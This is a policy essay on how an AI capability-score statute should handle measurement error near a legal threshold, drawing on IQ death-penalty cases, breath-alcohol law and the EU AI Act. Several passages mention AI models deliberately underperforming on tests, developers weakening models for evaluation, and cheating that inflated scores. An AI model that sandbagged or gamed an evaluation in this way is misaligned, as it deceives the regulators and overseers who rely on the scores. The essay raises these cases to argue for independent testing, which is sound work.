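Sotomayor cited the opposite view from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities, which had filed a brief in the case. The association said that when several scores are grouped far from the mean of 100, the true score is probably even further away. It attributed this to regression to the mean, which ordinarily implies the reverse. Very low scores are partly due to bad luck on average, so the best estimate of the true IQ is slightly closer to 100. For a score of 74 with a standard error of 3, the best estimate is about 75. The association's conclusion makes more sense for composites, where several low scores together do indicate a lower standing than their average suggests. Sotomayor took no side and gave the disagreement as a reason for the Court to wait.

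Alito's argument applies better to AI models than to people. Poor elicitation mostly lowers scores, and testers can often find the cause in the transcript, such as a crashed tool, fix it and run the task again. No one can repeat Smith's 1998 test with him better rested. An AI model may also fail on purpose, as a prisoner may, and its developer would often benefit from the failure.

Even so, an authority shouldn't assume that a model's highest score is the most accurate, because cheating, leaked answers and luck all raise scores. It should look for faults in high-scoring test runs as carefully as in low-scoring ones.

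The rule from the *Moore* case is also useful for AI scores. Suppose a model scores 79 with a band of 73 to 85, and the authority says the true score must be in the upper half because testers usually underestimate AI models. The authority would be reasoning as the Texas court did. A general tendency to underestimate models doesn't show whether this particular test did so. With an AI model, the authority can find out by improving the elicitation and testing again.

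AI models also lack a natural equivalent of the IQ mean. Test publishers test large samples of people, so psychologists know how scores are distributed and how far to adjust an extreme score toward the mean. The AGI Score has no comparable reference population, and any adjustment toward other models' scores would depend on which models the analyst included. The composite formula for IQ doesn't apply either, because AGI Score points are not distances from a population mean.

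### Breath-alcohol limits

Drink-driving law handles measurement error much more mechanically. Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, a suspect gives two breath specimens and the court uses the lower reading. The limit in England and Wales has long been 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but under a long-standing policy the authorities do not normally prosecute below 40.

Both allowances favor the driver. If the two readings have independent errors of equal size, the lower one averages a little more than half a standard error below the true value. The gap between 35 and 40 is a guard band. Together, the two allowances work like the lower-end rule.

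The British rule uses the lowest reading, the approach Alito objected to in Smith's case. The approach is easier to defend under the British rule because every suspect gives two specimens within minutes of each other, so the bias is small and about the same for everyone. The number of IQ tests varies from one prisoner to the next, and a person who has taken ten has many more chances of a low score than a person who has taken two.

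Washington State courts have disagreed over whether prosecutors must report measurement error. In *State v. Fausto* (2010), the King County District Court ruled that breath-test results were inadmissible unless the state also gave their uncertainty. A state appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. King County District Court West Division* (2013). It held that the missing uncertainty affected only how much weight the evidence deserved, so prosecutors could present the reading alone and the defence could challenge its accuracy.

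A judge could take the same approach to an AI score. The authority would present a score of 81, and the developer would have to explain why the true score might be 78. Developers can afford statisticians, so this would be less unfair to them than to an ordinary driver. But if the authority reported a 79 with no standard error, nobody would be representing the public to point out that the true score might be 82. A statute can avoid both problems by requiring a standard error with every official score.

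Courts can treat breath tests mechanically largely because the law limits the alcohol reading itself, so they don't have to decide whether the driver was really drunk. An IQ score is evidence of a condition that the law defines more broadly. The invented statute's wording resembles drink-driving law, since its duties depend only on whether a score reaches 80. But its purpose is closer to that of the law in the IQ cases, because legislators would care about what a model can do and use the score as a proxy for it.

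### What carries over to AI

The most useful principle from the IQ cases is that a score shouldn't be final when the test's measurement error could put the true value on the other side of the legal limit. A developer whose model scored 81 could cite the *Hall* decision to ask for a closer look, and so could someone worried about a model that scored 79. The decision gives no basis for favoring one over the other, because the justices were protecting prisoners from wrongful execution and had no reason to consider the reverse case.

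The stakes are also very different. An execution can't be undone, which justifies a long inquiry whenever there is real doubt. An unnecessary audit only takes a company's time and money, so a developer could not reasonably demand the same care before the authority orders one. The comparison is a little closer if the legal consequence is a permanent ban, though losing a product is still less serious than losing a life. Failing to identify a dangerous model could also do irreversible harm, but to people who are not parties to the case.

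Developers have far more control over an AI test than a prisoner has over an IQ test. A prisoner can try to fail, but a commercial publisher writes the questions and a trained examiner gives them. In Smith's case each side hired its own examiner, and the highest score, 78, came from the examiner his own lawyers chose. A developer can train a model to fail particular tasks, submit a weaker version, or switch off its memory for the test. Giving low scores the benefit of the doubt is therefore riskier for AI, unless the authority controls the configuration and runs the test itself.

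Courts considering an IQ of 72 can also use school records, relatives' testimony and standard tests of everyday skills, and clinicians have manuals that explain how to interpret them. Some comparable evidence exists for AI, such as results on other benchmarks and records of how a model performs in real use. METR used evidence of this kind when cheating made its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. But there is no accepted manual for weighing it, and the invented statute gives a court no second criterion to apply when the score is inconclusive. Legislators who want other evidence to count need to specify which evidence and what it has to show. Otherwise each case would depend on which side's expert the judge believed, as Smith's did.

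AI's clearest advantage over human test-takers is in retesting. People get better at IQ tests with practice and change as they age, and Smith's five scores were spread over decades. Testers can run an unchanged model five times in a week, and it gains nothing from practice if they clear its memory between runs. When the error range of an AI score straddles the threshold, testers should therefore repeat the test before a hearing is held. Other evidence would be needed mainly when the remaining error affects every run, as the majority warned can happen when tests are given in the same flawed way each time.

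The hearing would also have to be quick. Smith first raised his claim after the *Atkins* decision in 2002, and the courts did not finish with it until 2026. Developers replace their leading models within months, so an authority that allowed even one year of argument over a score of 79 might decide after the developer had withdrawn the model.

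## Deciding who bears the remaining uncertainty

More tests and a quick hearing will settle some close cases but not all, so the statute has to specify who loses when the evidence remains inconclusive.

### Four burdens that a law can separate

Lawyers often talk about "the burden" as if it were a single thing, but a statute can divide it into four:

- **Proof:** whether the developer must show that its model is below the line or the authority must show that it is above.
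- **Cost:** who pays for further administrations and graders.
- **Waiting:** whether the developer has the duties while the answer is pending.
- **Mistakes:** who takes the loss if the result turns out to be wrong.

The burden of proof and the cost of testing can fall on different parties. For example, the authority could have to prove the score using tests that the developer pays for.

Legislatures usually put the burden of proof on a company through a *rebuttable presumption*, a legal conclusion that stands unless the affected party disproves it. The invented statute could presume that a model is over the threshold whenever its uncertainty band reaches 80.

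The burden of proof matters little unless the law also sets a demanding standard of proof. Suppose a model scores 79 with a standard error of 3, and the threshold is 80. Under a flat prior, the probability that the true score is below 80 is 63%. If the developer only has to show that this is more likely than not, it succeeds without further evidence. If it has to show it with 95% confidence, it needs a score of about 75 or lower. If the authority instead has to show with 95% confidence that the true score is above the threshold, the duties start at 84.9. Switching the burden therefore moves the score at which the duties start by almost ten points under the 95% standard, but does not change it under the "more likely than not" standard.

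### The case for putting the burden on the developer

The developer knows better than anyone which prompts and tools work with its model, and it has the training records that would show whether the model had already seen the test questions. If the authority had to prove its case through a public interface, a developer could win by withholding this information.

But a law can require access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and infrastructure, up to everything the company's own employees can use. The Commission can also set minimum connection speeds and make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. Evaluators would still lack the developer's skill at elicitation, so the knowledge gap would shrink but not disappear. This is a stronger argument for a strict duty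 to cooperate than for a presumption.

The developer can also repeat the tests most cheaply, because the model is already running on its computers. If the average stays at 79 and all the errors are independent, the developer needs 25 administrations to show with 95% confidence that the true score is below 80. But if 4 of the 9 units of variance are shared, as in the earlier example, no number of administrations is enough, because the average would have to be below 76.7. Reducing the shared error takes different graders and set-ups, which the developer has no special advantage in providing.

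A better argument for a presumption is its effect on incentives. When the authority has to prove its case at 95% confidence, each extra point of standard error raises the score it needs by 1.6 points. The developer therefore gains from uncertainty as well as from a low score, and has a reason to delay tests and restrict access. A presumption reverses this incentive, because the developer can escape the duties only by narrowing the band.

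The presumption does not reduce a developer's incentive to score low, and may strengthen it. With four independent administrations, a developer facing the presumption has to average below 77.5, so holding the model back slightly may not be enough. Under either rule, someone other than the developer has to run the test.

### The case for putting the burden on the authority

A government that orders a company to do something normally has to show that the legal conditions for the order are met. This principle is strongest for punishments and has many exceptions elsewhere. Drug companies, for example, have to show that a medicine works before they can sell it. An outside audit is more like a licence condition than a fine, so it seems acceptable to presume that the model is over the threshold when requiring an audit. If the authority later wants to fine a developer for ignoring the duty, it should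 have to prove that the model was over the threshold.

A presumption can also treat similar developers very differently. Suppose two companies each have a model with a true score of 77 and must show with 95% confidence that it is below 80. One can afford to administer the test once, and the other can afford to administer it sixteen times. If the errors are independent, the poorer company succeeds 26% of the time and the richer one 99% of the time. Paying for four administrations for each company from a common fund would give both a 64% chance, which removes the unfairness between them but still leaves both with a sizeable risk of unnecessary duties.

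Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. If the law uses the best configuration that testers can find, the developer might therefore have to prove that no stranger could raise the score to 80 with a better scaffold, which nobody can do. But the authority can test an open-weight model without asking permission, so control over access is not a reason to presume against the developer.

The most serious objection is that an authority could benefit from its own bad measurements. Under a presumption at 95% confidence, a standard error of 6 would cover any model that scored above about 70. A standard error of 14 would cover GPT-5, which scored 57. The remedy is to cap the standard error the authority may use. With a cap of 3, the presumption could never cover a model that scored below 75, however careless the test. A developer that obstructed the test should not benefit from the cap,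 since it would have caused some of the error.

Neither side's case justifies giving one party all four burdens. The developer's advantages are good reasons to make it provide access and pay, while the danger of careless testing is a good reason to make the authority justify its result.

### The presumption in the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a presumption of this kind, but it is based on computing power instead of a score. Under *Article 51*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The term means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect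 the model against theft. These duties also apply to open-weight models.

The Act also lets the Commission add benchmarks to the criteria through a delegated act, a rule it makes under powers in the original law. A composite capability score could enter European law this way.

The European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, sets out how a developer can contest the presumption. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may attach arguments that the model is an exception, but the Commission must reject them if the developer can't demonstrate this.

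The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) put the burden of evidence on the developer. The test is whether the developer's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, and it has no numerical confidence level. The developer can submit benchmark results, including forecasts for a model still in training. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The developer also has to compare its model with the most advanced ones at the time, so the standard rises as they improve.

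A developer that contests the classification still has the duties while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission rejects the developer's arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the developer.

The Commission can also use other criteria to designate a model that is below the compute threshold. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but only with new reasons and after six months, which could be most of the model's commercial life.

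### The 30% margin for compute estimates

Compute has measurement error too. The European Commission's guidelines let developers use any method of estimation, provided that they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. One method multiplies the number of chips by the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Another, for many large language models, is

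C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 30% margin gives a range from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, which straddles the threshold. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ would do the same.

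Under the guidelines, developers should notify the Commission if the estimated value meets the threshold, and otherwise keep monitoring their compute. This amounts to the measured-score rule with a cap on the error. A developer with an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ doesn't have to notify the Commission yet, even though the true figure could be above the threshold. It must still document its assumptions and the uncertainty. The weakness is that the developer chooses the method and judges its accuracy, so a company with two reasonable estimates could report the lower one.

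The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In practice, where the threshold is set may matter more than the margin. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to an update.

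The European approach would also need changes before it could work for a score. Compute is a proxy for capability, so a developer can accept the compute figure and still argue that its model is weak. Under the invented statute, the duties depend on the score itself, so the developer can dispute only the measurement.

### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

Companies sometimes act before anyone has proved that a model has crossed a risk threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber risk level in the company's safety framework. On 1 September, it designated the model Critical.

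Treating a model as over the threshold because the evidence can't rule that out has the same effect as the upper-end rule. The approach is quick, and it lets the people who know most about the model make the first decision.

Whether anyone can rule out a given true score depends on how confident they want to be. At 95% confidence, a developer can rule out a true score of 80 when its model measures 75. At 99.9% confidence, it couldn't do so even if the model measured 71. A company that writes its own framework also chooses how much evidence is enough, and can change that standard later.

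OpenAI's decision is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a statute. Describing a model as possibly Critical affected the company's obligations under its own policy. If the same words triggered a legal duty, the company's lawyers might advise against using them. A legislature could still encourage early warnings by letting a developer accept the duties without admitting that its model had crossed the legal threshold.

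### The expert panel in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

By contrast, a private contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in October 2025, would have an independent expert panel verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that confirmation or through 2030, whichever came first.

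OpenAI had to start the process and would keep paying while the panel deliberated, so it bore the burden of any delay. Unlike a developer under the invented statute, OpenAI stood to gain from a finding that its model was capable enough. The announcement didn't specify who would choose the experts or what they should do if the evidence was inconclusive.

The panel has probably lost its purpose. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged (Willison, 2026). Then in April Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence for models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that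 the clause is gone. The announcement mentions neither the panel nor the research methods, so part of the arrangement could survive.

The companies replaced a trigger that was hard to measure with dates, which don't require a panel. A legislature could similarly require audits of every large developer at fixed intervals and use the score only to decide how thorough each audit should be. An error of a point or two would then have smaller consequences.

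### Who appoints the scorer

The burden of proof means little if one side controls the person who produces the evidence. Aguilera Briones proposes asking who wrote a definition of AGI, who gains from it, who certifies the result and who may revise it. He or she argues that a criterion is less suitable as a public standard, though not necessarily wrong, if its author gains from a particular verdict. The same reasoning applies to whoever grades the answers.

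The developer can test its own model quickly and cheaply, which is good enough for screening. It could report its score to the authority, which would then check every model near the threshold and a random sample of the others. But the developer's own score is a poor basis for the final result in a close case, where one generous or harsh grading decision can change the legal outcome.

**A regulator** has no product to sell, but it may lack the staff to do the grading. The EU's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. Grading one model on GDPval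 would take one person about a year, so a unit of that size could not grade many models by hand.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. It can choose them from its scientific panel or through an open call. The panel has 60 members, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

**An accredited auditor** is an outside firm that a recognised body has approved. The Frontier Act, the House bill described earlier, would require audits of AI developers. If developers hire their own auditors, those who want repeat business may be lenient. The authority can avoid this by assigning auditors from a list, perhaps by lot.

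The EU's rules on independence are a useful model. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert, but the Commission may remove one on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify. This standard prevents a developer from rejecting every strict evaluator. But a strict reading of the 12-month test could exclude some of the best evaluators, because they gain experience by working with developers. The Commission accepted in its 2025 guidelines that outside evaluation was still developing and that methods might be inconsistent at first.

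An embedded evaluator works inside the company but answers to an outside organisation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for third-party evaluators and for an antitrust waiver that would let companies coordinate on safety. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of his proposal had already become law in Europe in August 2025.

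An embedded evaluator could see whether a developer had weakened a model for the test or withheld its best scaffold. But an evaluator who works with a company's staff every day may come to sympathise with them, as New York's teachers did with their students. It would make sense for embedded evaluators to certify the configuration and the elicitation, and for outside graders to mark the answers without knowing the total score.

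### Who pays for better tests

Esposito and Zhang give an economic reason not to leave the cost of testing to private firms. In their model, a benchmark's validity produces value for society, but its private producer receives only a share α < 1 of that value. Society does best if investment continues until another dollar adds only a dollar of value. The producer stops earlier, when its share of the added value falls to a dollar, so it invests too little.

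This follows from the assumption that producers can't collect the full value, and the paper doesn't estimate α. The assumption is plausible for a legal test, because people who benefit from catching a dangerous AI model don't pay the firm that tested it. A developer near the threshold might even prefer a less accurate test, but the paper's model doesn't include that possibility.

A levy would fund testing without letting developers choose their own graders. Developers would pay into a fund according to their revenue, and the authority would spend it on questions, graders and a fixed number of test administrations for each model. Large companies would pay most of the cost, but a small open-weight developer's model would be tested as many times as theirs.

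### Who answers for a wrong result

When a wrong result is due to chance alone, the authority need only lift the duties once better evidence arrives, because compensating every unlucky developer would discourage it from acting in close cases. If the authority made an avoidable mistake, such as using a faulty answer key, it should refund the cost of the audit. If the developer concealed something, it should pay a penalty and accept the duties from the date of the original test.

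A missed trigger raises a harder question, because the people harmed had no part in the test. Suppose a model scores 76, so its developer avoids the duties, and the model later helps someone commit a serious cyberattack. The developer might argue in court that the official score proved its model safe. If judges accepted that, the victims would bear the losses caused by the measurement error. The statute should therefore state that the score decides only whether the duties apply, and that a developer with a low score can still be liable for carelessness.

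EU law also lets the Commission reverse an exemption if the facts change substantially or the developer gave misleading information. The invented statute would need a similar power in case someone later finds an easy way to raise a model's score.

### Three allocations for a score of 79

These choices matter a lot for the model with a measured score of 79 and a standard error of 3. Suppose each rule allows three more administrations with independent errors and averages all four scores.

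Under a *presumption against the developer* at the 95% standard, the duties begin at once, because a score of 79 is too high to show that the true score is below 80. The developer has to hire an auditor while the tests continue. The duties end only if the average of all four scores is below 77.5, so the three new scores have to average about 77 or less.

If the *authority has to prove its case* at 95% confidence, no duties apply at a score of 79. The authority needs a four-score average of about 82.5, so the new scores have to average at least 83.6. Meanwhile, the developer can release the model without an audit. If it publishes the weights, nobody can recall them if a later result puts the model above the threshold.

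Under *interim duties with a retest deadline*, the developer immediately takes on light duties: keeping records, reporting serious incidents and notifying the authority before any release. The authority has 30 days to complete the three administrations of the test. It then applies the rule that counts a missed trigger four times as much as a false one. If the average score is at least 78.7, the full duties start. Otherwise, the interim duties end.

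If the three new scores also average 79, the developer has the full duties under the presumption and under the interim arrangement, but none if the authority has to prove its case. The table shows how the chance of ending up with the full duties after a first score of 79 depends on the model's true score.

| True score | Presumption against the developer | Interim duties, then the cost-based rule | Proof by the authority |
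|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 27% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 78 | 71% | 35% | Under 0.1% |
| 80 | 96% | 78% | 2% |
| 82 | Over 99% | 97% | 17% |

Requiring the authority to prove its case misses about five out of six models with a true score of 82. The presumption catches nearly all of them but also imposes an audit on most models with a true score of 78. The interim arrangement does better in the middle mainly because of its final decision rule, which a legislature could adopt without the interim duties. Those duties give the public some protection for a month, with little burden on the developer.

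The interim duties work only if neither side gains by missing the deadline. The developer would benefit from delay if the duties lapsed after 30 days, and the authority would benefit if they automatically became full duties. A missed deadline should therefore count against whichever side caused it. If a server failure or another accident caused the delay, the authority could have one short extension and then decide using the scores it had.

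The EU's power to order interim measures is narrower. It lets the Commission keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin, but only when there is urgency, a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. A developer whose model scores 79 hasn't breached anything, so the invented statute would have to create its interim duties explicitly. Keeping a model off the market because of one inconclusive score would also be hard to justify.

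### What the statutory clause has to settle

The invented statute has only one sentence about when the duties begin. To work in a close case, it would need to settle at least six points.

| Point | What the clause must fix | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | The model version, tools, memory and budget, and who confirms them | The best configuration found within a fixed budget, certified by an embedded evaluator before the test |
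| Confidence level | Who must show what, how strongly, and the largest standard error allowed | Full duties if there is at least a 20% chance that the true score is 80 or more, with a maximum standard error of 1.5 for the average |
| Number of administrations | When testing starts and stops, and how to combine the scores | One, then three more if the score is from 70 to 90, with all four averaged |
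| Grader | Who appoints, pays and can remove the graders | Independent graders whom the authority picks by lot and pays from a levy |
| Default while pending | Which duties apply, for how long, and what happens after a delay | Light interim duties for 30 days, with any delay counting against the side that caused it |
| Appeal | Who can appeal, on what grounds, and whether the duties continue | Either side within 21 days, on faults in the test, with the current duties continuing |

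The 20% chance reflects the four-to-one cost ratio, so a legislature that preferred another ratio would change the percentage. If the authority couldn't reduce the standard error to 1.5 within four administrations of the test, perhaps because its graders disagreed, it would have to improve the test before imposing the full duties.

The 21 days match the minimum that the EU gives developers to respond in writing before a fine. *Hall v. Florida* supports allowing some challenge when the margin of error spans the threshold, but an appeal shouldn't entitle the losing side to a new series of tests. The reviewers should instead check whether the testers followed the specification and whether the graders applied their rules. If they find a fault, the authority should correct it in all four administrations, whether that raises or lowers the average.
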